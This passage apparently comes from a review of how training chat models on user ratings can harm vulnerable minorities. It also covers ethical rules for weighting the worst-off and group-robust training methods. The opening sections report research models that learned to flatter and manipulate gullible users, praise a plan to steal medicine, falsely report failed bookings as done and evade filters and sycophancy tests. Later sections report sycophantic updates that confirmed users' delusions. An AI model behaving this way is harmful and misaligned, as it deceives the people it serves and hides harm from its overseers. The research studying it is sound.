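The most important of the four settings was a therapy chatbot. Each simulated user wrote about one of twelve problems, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence. The chatbot also received notes on the user's age, job, history and character traits, presented as its memory of earlier sessions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the users' messages and the notes.

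At first, every simulated user was gameable and rewarded the model for supporting their harmful wish, and within a few rounds of training the model was encouraging it. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called the plan "a clever one" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

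Not everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to steal, so the researchers made most of the therapy users non-gameable. The notes on these users described them as independent, and the simulated ratings no longer rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers could switch the trained model between the two kinds of answer by changing only the character traits in the notes.

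To test whether the description "gullible" had made the targeting too easy, Williams and colleagues ran several variations in which half the users were gameable. In one, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to exploit the gameable ones faster than when they were described as gullible. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful with them. In another variation, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal the difference. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A developer therefore can't prevent targeting just by deleting words such as "vulnerable" from a model's memory, because the model can use any clue that correlates with gameable feedback.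 It also harms users it mistakes for gameable ones.

A share of 2% is still nearly thirty times the 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell, but when such users are rarer, a harmful answer that earns approval is less likely to turn up during training. The experiment doesn't show how rare a group must be before targeting stops. The model's small size doesn't seem to explain the result, because training on gameable feedback also produced harmful behaviour in larger models, including a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters.

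### Defences that failed and tests that missed the change

Developers commonly mix safety examples into later training so that a model doesn't forget how to behave. Williams and colleagues did this in every round, using two public datasets. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. The split objective may explain this. Safety examples look different from gameable users' prompts, so a model can answer the safety examples well and still exploit those users.

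The researchers also tried removing bad examples. Before each round of training, they used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to read the conversations and reject those it classified as harmful. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. The filters often reduced harm, but none did so reliably. In the therapy setting, the judge caught most of the flagrant cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed many of these conversations, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors.

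Ordinary testing often failed to reveal the problem. The researchers ran two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth. In one, a user suggests a right or wrong answer to a quiz question. In the other, a user asks for comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution and says whether they like it. A third test measured how often the model completed sentences offensively. On these tests, models trained entirely on gameable feedback often scored about the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original. Adding safety data improved some scores although the harm in the therapy setting continued, so a developer who relied on these tests could have been falsely reassured.

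The test prompts contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A better sample of users would have been of limited help, because a model that harms 2% of them still scores 98%.

Reading the model's reasoning gave little protection either. When the researchers had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, but anyone who took this reasoning at face value would have concluded that the model was trying to help.

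### Can simulated users settle the question?

One could object that the experiment assumed its conclusion, because the researchers instructed a language model to approve of harmful answers and training then produced them. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general, and that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They reply that the 2% result makes this less important, because a model can learn to target users even when only a small minority give such feedback.

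Williams and colleagues also point to a study with human participants by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing people of wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Since raters should be harder to manipulate than users, Williams and colleagues regard the result as a conservative indication of what training on user feedback would do. Repeating the therapy experiment with real people would be very expensive and ethically doubtful.

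This reply makes a convincing case that targeting can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it does. Real ratings are noisier than simulated ones, and many people never rate an answer. Commercial developers also combine users' ratings with other reward signals, while in these experiments the ratings were usually the whole reward. The experiments also leave open what happens when a company gives such ratings more influence over a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

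### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, partly reproduced in a post on its developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

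The problem got past OpenAI's review because automated tests of the model's behaviour mostly looked fine and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, and afterwards described this as "the wrong call". It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good.

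The episode is good evidence that average approval can mislead a developer, this time with real users. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal, because the update also changed several other things, including how the model used memory, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The flattery was general enough for the company to recognize the problem by 27 April, so the episode is not evidence of targeting. Targeted flattery would be much harder to notice. If the update had flattered only one user in 1,400, almost everyone would have found ChatGPT normal, and most of those affected would have had no complaint.

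### How people rated harmful conversations with Claude

To look for gameable approval among real users, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They classified these on the same scales of disempowerment potential as their December sample. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or personal decisions. The pattern was much the same across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

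The December sample gives an idea of what these users approved of. Distorted beliefs most often formed when Claude agreed with something the user already suspected. In some severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that government agencies or relatives were spying on the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Anthropic stresses that users actively asked for the verdicts and instructions that Claude gave them.

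The ratings are limited evidence. Each one covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. The researchers couldn't know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People also choose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic thinks very good and very bad ones are probably over-represented.

High ratings from some users harm others only if training rewards the behaviour that earned them. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They assembled 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had the reward model pick the best answer from batches of increasing size. If it favoured disempowering answers, it would pick them more often from larger batches, but how often it picked them hardly changed.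 This is more reassuring than the users' own ratings, which lean towards such answers. It also means that training harder on this reward would not remove the behaviour. The result is approximate, since the model that graded the answers sometimes gave different grades to answers with no apparent difference.

Disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user appeared to be. Targeting could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that people in a crisis bring more of the problems in which a model can mislead them, and may ask for reassurance more often. Disempowerment potential also became more common during 2025 in conversations that users rated, even though Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who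 leave ratings may have changed.

Conversations with signs that users had done something they regretted had a much lower proportion of thumbs-up than average. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still gave more thumbs-up than average. Most of them went on believing it, although some had lost money or ended relationships. In the December sample, signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of a regretted action in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to the same conversation to report what happened next. A developer who asked users for a second rating some weeks later would learn about many of the regretted messages but much less about the delusions,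 because a person who still believes one has no reason to change the rating.

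## How much extra weight the worst-off should get

A developer with good evidence of its users' welfare would still have to weigh serious harm to a few people against a small benefit to nearly everyone. Suppose an update makes a chat model warmer and more encouraging. Out of every million users, 999,300 gain one unit of welfare each from slightly more pleasant conversations. The other 700 are in a manic or psychotic episode, and each loses $h$ units. The 700 matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, and the rest of the example is invented. How large does $h$ have to be before the developer should drop the update?

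### Votes and welfare

If everyone voted for the version that was better for them, the update would win by 999,300 to 700 however large $h$ was. Adding up welfare can give the opposite result because the total depends on how badly each person is hurt. Severe harm to a few people can therefore outweigh a mild benefit to many, even if nobody's welfare gets extra weight.

Preference data do contain some information about intensity, since under the Bradley-Terry model people choose more consistently as the gap between two answers grows. But once someone always chooses the same answer, a larger gap no longer changes the data. Suppose that a unit of welfare equals a unit of reward and that users judge their own interests correctly. If $h$ is 3, a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons scores the update higher by 0.998, close to the true average gain of 0.997. If $h$ is 3,000, the reward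 model still scores the update higher by 0.997, although the update lowers average welfare by 1.1. Real users in a manic episode would often choose the update, which makes the error slightly worse.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that populations with very different levels of welfare can produce identical comparison data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as "distortion", the average utility of the best possible model divided by that of the model training produces. A distortion of 2 means the trained model provides half the average utility that the best possible model would.

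*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a related gap in RLHF. When RLHF converges, the effects of small changes in the training data on total welfare average to zero across data sources. If the sources were weighted to maximize total welfare, the effect would be zero for each source. Where it isn't, a developer could raise total welfare by giving some sources more weight and others less. This is a reason to reweight the data even without any special concern for the worst-off.

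### The sum of welfare

Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total $\sum_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the welfare of user $i$. The update raises the total as long as $700h$ is less than 999,300, so the developer should reject it once $h$ exceeds about 1,428.

The economist John Harsanyi defends a version of this rule with a thought experiment in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He argues that a person makes a moral judgement about two societies by choosing between them as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in either one. A rational chooser would pick the society with the higher expected utility, which is the one with the higher average utility. For the update, the expected gain is $0.9993-0.0007h$, which reaches zero at the same value of $h$.

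Harsanyi also made a more formal argument in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. He assumed that individuals and society both have preferences between risky prospects that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that society's preferences treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. It follows that society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. Anyone who rejects the sum must reject at least one of these assumptions.

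On Harsanyi's account, the risks people accept show how much things matter to them. A person who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 values the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Similarly, a rough test for $h$ is whether someone would accept a 0.07% chance of the harm in exchange for slightly more pleasant conversations. Few people would accept a one-in-1,400 risk of losing their home, or their life, for that. If the harm is this serious, the sum is enough to reject the update without extra weight for the worst-off.

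### Priority to the worse-off

Adding up everyone's welfare gives a unit of welfare the same value whether it goes to a contented person or a desperate one. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Its usual formula is $\sum_i f(w_i)$, where $w_i$ is person $i$'s welfare and $f$ rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, so a unit of welfare adds more moral value when it goes to someone worse off.

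Parfit begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent of two children can move to a city, where one child would get special treatment for a painful disability, or to a suburb, where the other, healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. Many people feel that there is still a strong reason to choose the city, and adding up the children's gains can't explain it.

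The Priority View concerns how badly off people are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

To apply the view to the update, a developer has to choose $f$ and know how well off people were beforehand. Suppose $f$ is the natural logarithm and most users start at a level of 10,000. If the 700 also start at 10,000, the developer should reject the update once $h$ exceeds about 1,330, which is only slightly stricter than the limit the sum gives. If they start at 2,000, the limit falls to about 266. Most of the extra weight therefore comes from being badly off beforehand. Being easy to hurt adds little priority by itself, because the sum already counts the larger harm.

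The Priority View does not specify how steep $f$ should be. Parfit accepts this, and holds that large enough benefits to the better-off can outweigh benefits to the worse-off, and that we can only use judgement to decide when they do.

### Maximin, and the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi

Maximin ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is, so it maximizes $\min_i w_i$. It comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the principles for their society's basic institutions behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. He argues that they would choose institutions that make the worst-off position as good as possible, because any of them might end up in it.

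Harsanyi accepts the veil of ignorance but thinks maximin is an irrational way to choose behind it. He gives the example of someone in New York who is offered a tedious job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which they would have to fly to. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin must turn it down, however safe flying is. Harsanyi adds that the same reasoning would stop anyone from ever crossing a street.

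Harsanyi's moral counterexamples to maximin are harder to answer. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Maximin gives the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. In general, maximin puts the smallest benefit to the worst-off person ahead of the largest benefits to everybody else.

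Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a principle of fairness differs from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the first that don't rely on the second. If those reasons succeed, the Chicago example doesn't count against the fairness principle. In response to the medical example, Rawls said that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing a society and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", because a health service faces the same choice when it allocates care among hundreds of thousands of people.

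Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved can't make the difference. Rawls could still say that a society's basic institutions differ in kind from other decisions, but that would help a developer very little, since it is unclear whether a chat model with a billion users is more like an institution or a doctor with a great many patients. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two disagree about moral ideals more than about decision theory. Rawls's framework represents autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility.

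Rawls also appeals to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi answers that if someone had no prior right to a resource, denying it to them because others need it more doesn't use them as a means. This answer works for the antibiotic but less well for the update, which would take away something the 700 already had.

If the 700 are already the worst-off users, maximin rejects the update for any $h$ above zero. But suppose the 700 start at 2,000, and the worst-off person is a lonely user at 500 who gains one unit from the warmer replies. Maximin then favours the update as long as $h$ is below 1,500, because each of the 700 stays above the lonely user's original 500. In this case maximin permits harms that the sum would forbid, because it protects whoever is worst off, who may not be the person the model harms.

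### Limited aggregation

Many people think that the number of people affected should matter when the harms are similar in size, but that no number of trivial benefits can justify a grave harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that it should do so however many people are watching. Adding up the harms to everyone implies instead that, with enough disappointed viewers, the station should leave Jones there.

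Scanlon's explanation is that a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
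4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The rule maximizes $\sum_{i\in R}s_i$, where $s_i$ is the strength of a satisfied claim and $R$ is the set of relevant claims.

Voorhoeve also offers a test of relevance. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. For example, a person may spend their own money to avoid becoming paraplegic instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Headaches fail the test because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

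Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, as maximin requires, and about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death, as the sum implies. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

Suppose that a gain of one unit is relevant only to losses of up to 100. The developer should then reject the update once $h$ exceeds 100, even if a billion people gained. Voorhoeve's test suggests that slightly more pleasant conversations are not relevant to the loss of a home. However, this argument goes beyond Voorhoeve's theory, which covers public action against naturally occurring harms when the outcomes are certain. A developer usually knows only the risks, and people often accept a tiny risk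 of disaster for a small convenience. That would be a better defence of the update if everyone faced the same risk, but someone with bipolar disorder faces a much higher risk than most users.

*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) shows that limited aggregation also has a problem when people on the same side have claims of different strengths. Tomlin assumes that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and severe impairment to death, but that mild impairment is not relevant to death. He also assumes that ten cases of severe impairment outweigh one death, and ten of mild impairment outweigh one of severe. A rescuer who can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment should therefore save the ten. Then the same number of people facing mild impairment join each side. If relevance depends on the strongest claim on the opposing side, only those who join the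 dying person count. Enough of them would reverse the choice, even though both sides gained equally.

The alternative, comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side, also has an odd result. A thousand people facing mild impairment outweigh ten facing severe impairment. But if a dying person joins the thousand, the claims of mild impairment are no longer relevant, and the ten outweigh the one death. The rescuer should then abandon the larger group because someone in greater need has joined it.

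Nearly every update to a chat model has mixed effects of this kind. For example, the warmer model may persuade someone among the 999,300 to see a doctor in time. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, adds that Voorhoeve's theory can require choices that form a cycle, though Tomlin finds the replies to that older objection convincing. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the approach against Tomlin. Until this is settled, a developer can use the approach with most confidence where the benefits on one side are all trivial.

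The rules give these limits for the update:

| Rule | Reject the update when | What the developer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Never | Which version each user prefers |
| Sum of welfare | $h$ exceeds 1,428 | The sizes of gains and losses on one scale |
| Priority, with a logarithmic $f$ | $h$ exceeds 1,330 if the 700 start at 10,000, or 266 if they start at 2,000 | The same, plus starting levels and the shape of $f$ |
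| Maximin | $h$ exceeds 0, if the 700 are already the worst-off | Who is worst-off before and after |
| Limited aggregation | $h$ exceeds 100, if relevance ends there | The sizes of claims, and where relevance ends |

When the harm is a death or financial ruin and the benefit is a more pleasant tone, $h$ is probably well above 1,428, so a developer doesn't need to choose between these theories. The choice matters for moderate harms, such as a purchase that someone regrets for months.

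### What the case for extra weight assumes

Every rule in the table except the majority vote requires comparing different people's welfare, which Rawls doubted anyone could do reliably. Harsanyi replies that everyone does it daily, for instance when deciding which friend needs help more. To compare well, a person has to imagine having the other's tastes as well as their circumstances. Someone judging whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish should ask whether the students like fish. Harsanyi admits that such judgements are often wrong and that maximin has the practical advantage of needing fewer of them. A developer using maximin still has to recognize who is worst-off, but doesn't have to measure how much everyone else gains.

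If a developer compares training losses instead of welfare, a group may look worst off only because its members are hard to predict. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) gives an example that uses data on workers in North Dakota to predict income from age. A better model could reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. One standard method minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error possible for that group. It achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but its predictions for white workers were worse than guessing the average. Maximizing the smallest percentage improvement instead gave both groups 57%. The choice of what to compare can therefore matter as much as the choice of ethical rule.

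The argument for extra weight also assumes that developers can identify the worst-off. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives, those who are worse off now, and those with the most urgent needs. A wealthy executive in a manic episode may have had a better life than most users and still be in more danger this week than any of them. A rule based on whole lives would give the executive no extra weight. Because a chat model affects people at particular times in their lives, their present condition seems the better guide, although Rawls and many others compare whole lives.

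Ratings are a poor way to find the worst-off users. A developer who looked for low ratings would find dissatisfied users but miss one who is delighted that the model has confirmed a delusion. Any extra weight therefore has to apply to a measure of users' welfare, not their approval.

The share of the harm that the model causes also matters. Suppose 700 users come to harm after the update, but 560 of them would have anyway. The update has then harmed 140 people, and under the sum the limit on $h$ rises from 1,428 to about 7,100. Some philosophers would add that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If so, a developer has a stronger duty to stop a model from urging someone to borrow against their house than to make it detect that the person is ill. This distinction plays no part in the sum, the Priority View or maximin, which depend only on how people fare.

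Finally, changing the model may not be the best way to protect people. If a bank's delay on large loans would prevent the same losses while letting 999,300 people keep the warmer replies, the delay would be better under every rule here. Families, doctors and crisis lines may also do more for a person in danger than a change of tone could, but only if somebody knows about the danger. A first episode comes without that warning, and an isolated user may have told only the chatbot. Developers have good reason to rely less on the model where outside protection demonstrably works, but they can't assume that it does.

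### Levelling down

Concern for the worst-off can turn into concern about the gap between them and everyone else. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself face what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If everyone who can see went blind, the inequality between the sighted and the blind would disappear. These egalitarians must say that this would be better in one respect, even though it would help nobody. On the Priority View, it would not be better in any respect.

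Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that blinding people would be much worse overall. Parfit (2012) answers that this is not enough, because a theory can also be wrong about what makes an outcome better in any respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection by rejecting the idea it relies on, that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. For example, it seems bad if the most evil mass murderers fare better than saints, even if this is bad for none of them. Egalitarians can also hold that the worse-off have a claim to be raised up but no claim to see others brought down. On that view, people should correct the injustice of inequality by helping someone, and levelling down achieves nothing.

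Software developers can level down without believing in equality if their target is to close a gap between groups. Suppose a model gives good answers to 95% of ordinary users and 80% of users in distress. Raising the 80% to 95% would close the gap, but so would lowering the 95% to 80%. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures have this defect, because they define fairness as a smaller difference between groups and often achieve it by making some or all of the groups worse off. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found signs of this in a real product. A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in who saw ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. Meta's system did so, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

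Maximin is safer in this respect because it aims to raise the welfare of the worst-off and ignores the gap between them and everyone else. *M$^2$FGB* (2025) notes that minimizing the loss of the worst-served group never hurts a better-off group without some gain to the worse-off, provided the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has no false optima. Training a large language model isn't a convex problem, so this result doesn't cover it. Plain maximin also ranks two outcomes equally if the worst-off fare equally well in both, even if everyone else does better in one of them. Rawls's refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on.

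*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests another safeguard, which is to combine a demand for equality with a threshold for each group, based on how the group would fare without any fairness requirement. The threshold would count against a chat model refusing all discussion of grief. That refusal might narrow the gap between bereaved users and everyone else, but it would leave many bereaved users worse off than before.

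## Training for the worst-served group: distributionally robust optimization

Machine learning has a close counterpart to maximin. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over one population, the people and prompts in the training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) considers a whole set of possible populations and minimizes the average loss on whichever of them the model handles worst:

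$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $z$ for a training example, $\ell$ for the loss on that example, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the set of populations, called the uncertainty set. This set determines how cautious the training is. DRO is the same as ordinary training if the set contains only the training data, whereas the objective depends only on the single worst example if the set contains every conceivable population.

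Group DRO restricts the set to mixtures of $K$ known groups of people. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss for group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is the group's weight in the mixture, with all the weights adding up to 1, then

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g L_g(\theta)=\max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Training therefore minimizes the worst-group loss, which is the average loss of whichever group the model currently serves worst. The sizes of the groups don't appear in the formula, so seven people in 10,000 can count for as much as everyone else together.

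The earlier example of a risky plan, in which most raters prefer the validating reply with probability 0.7 and the other 0.07% with probability 0.1, shows how far this can move a model. If the reward model gives the validating reply a probability $q$ of winning, the two groups' losses are

$$L_{\text{majority}}(q)=-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$$

$$L_{\text{minority}}(q)=-0.1\log q-0.9\log(1-q)$$

Ordinary training sets $q$ at almost exactly 0.7, where the loss is 0.61 for the majority and 1.12 for the minority. Reducing $q$ lowers the minority's loss and raises the majority's. Group DRO reduces $q$ until the two losses are equal, which happens at $q=0.5$, where both are 0.69. The gap between the two rewards falls from 0.845 to zero, so the reward model no longer favours either reply for any user.

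### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to DPO, the method that trains a chat model directly on comparisons. Their Group Robust Preference Optimization requires a group label for every comparison and adds that label to the prompt. It treats training as a game between the model, which lowers the weighted loss, and the weights, which rise for groups with high losses. If $N$ is the number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from group $g$, each training step goes as follows:

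1. Pick a group at random, with probability $N_g/N$, and draw one of its comparisons.
2. Calculate the model's loss $\ell$ on that comparison.
3. Multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the comparison, scaling the adjustment by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

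The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for how rarely the first step samples a small group. Each update multiplies the previous weight, so a group's weight reflects all its losses so far, not just the latest one.

A variant of the method calculates every group's loss at once, which makes it easier to follow by hand. Suppose that three groups start with equal weights, that their losses are 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2, and that the step size is 1. The multipliers are $e^{0.4}=1.49$, $e^{0.5}=1.65$ and $e^{1.2}=3.32$, which add up to 6.46. Since the starting weights are equal, they cancel, and the new weights are

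$$\frac{1.49}{6.46}\approx 0.23,\qquad \frac{1.65}{6.46}\approx 0.26,\qquad \frac{3.32}{6.46}\approx 0.51$$

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give weights of 0.14, 0.17 and 0.69. Normally, the model improves on the third group as that group's weight rises, which slows the shift.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons, repeating each test 20 times. They compared it with ordinary training and with a simpler remedy, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Their method achieved the lowest worst-group loss. When the groups differed only in size, with one supplying 20% of the data, the simpler remedy did almost as well. Their method's advantage was much larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, because weighting by size doesn't correct for differences in difficulty.

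In some of the artificial tests, a robust version of identity preference optimization (IPO) reduced the worst-group loss but picked worse actions for the worst-served group than ordinary IPO did. IPO is a relative of DPO that uses a squared error. The researchers attribute the worse choices to overfitting.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country and asked for its people's opinion on a question. The winning answer was the most popular one in that country, and the losing answer was picked at random from the other options. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version, although the paper shows the size of these gains only in graphs. Training shifted weight towards the two countries on which the model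 did worst at the start.

This is fair evidence that the method helps groups whose preferences are hard for a model to learn. But the smallest group, China, made up 309 of the 2,539 examples, or 12%, which is about 170 times the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The prompt also named the country, so the model could learn a separate answer for each one. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the method can find a compromise between people who send the same prompt but want different things.

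### Inferring the groups from people's choices

Developers often have no group labels. The max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues needs only a record of which choices came from the same person. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm then assigns each person to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to estimate something the data doesn't record.

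The second stage trains a single chat model $\pi$ for all the groups:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big[\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

In each round, the algorithm evaluates the chat model for each group $u$ using that group's own reward $r_u$. It then takes a step of ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward of the lowest-scoring group.

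In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but not short, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both. This was a favourable case because the two preferences were compatible.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with contrasting tastes. In the first pair, described earlier, one group preferred elementary-school-level answers and the other preferred PhD-level answers. GPT-4 again simulated all the raters. With 30 training users from each of two groups, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained model's answers to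 the original model's.

| Pair | Group | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First | Minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | Majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | Minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | Majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third | Minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The minority does 10 to 15 points better under max-min than under a single reward trained on 10:1 data, and the majority does no worse. However, the max-min method learned its groups from an even split of users, so a single reward trained on 1:1 data is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the minority gains only 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, so chance alone could move a win rate by about seven points.

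The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but people's choices show only the differences between rewards within their own group. Adding 5 to every score from the worst-off group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but the group would no longer look worst off. The developer's choice of zero point for each group's scale therefore partly determines which group the algorithm helps.

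Sorting people by their choices is unlikely to find the rarest users. If a developer looks for two groups among a million people, the algorithm will normally split them by their biggest disagreement, such as whether they prefer long or short answers, rather than separate out 700 people who differ from the rest. It also cannot separate people who make the same choices. A user in a manic episode who enjoys praise for a business plan makes the same choice as most healthy users, so the algorithm puts them in the same group.

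### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, do without groups altogether. Their starting point is that people whom a product serves badly tend to stop using it. Once they leave, they supply no more data, so the next version of the model serves people like them even worse. If $\lambda_k$ is the number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ is their average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, then

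$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k\big)+b_k$$

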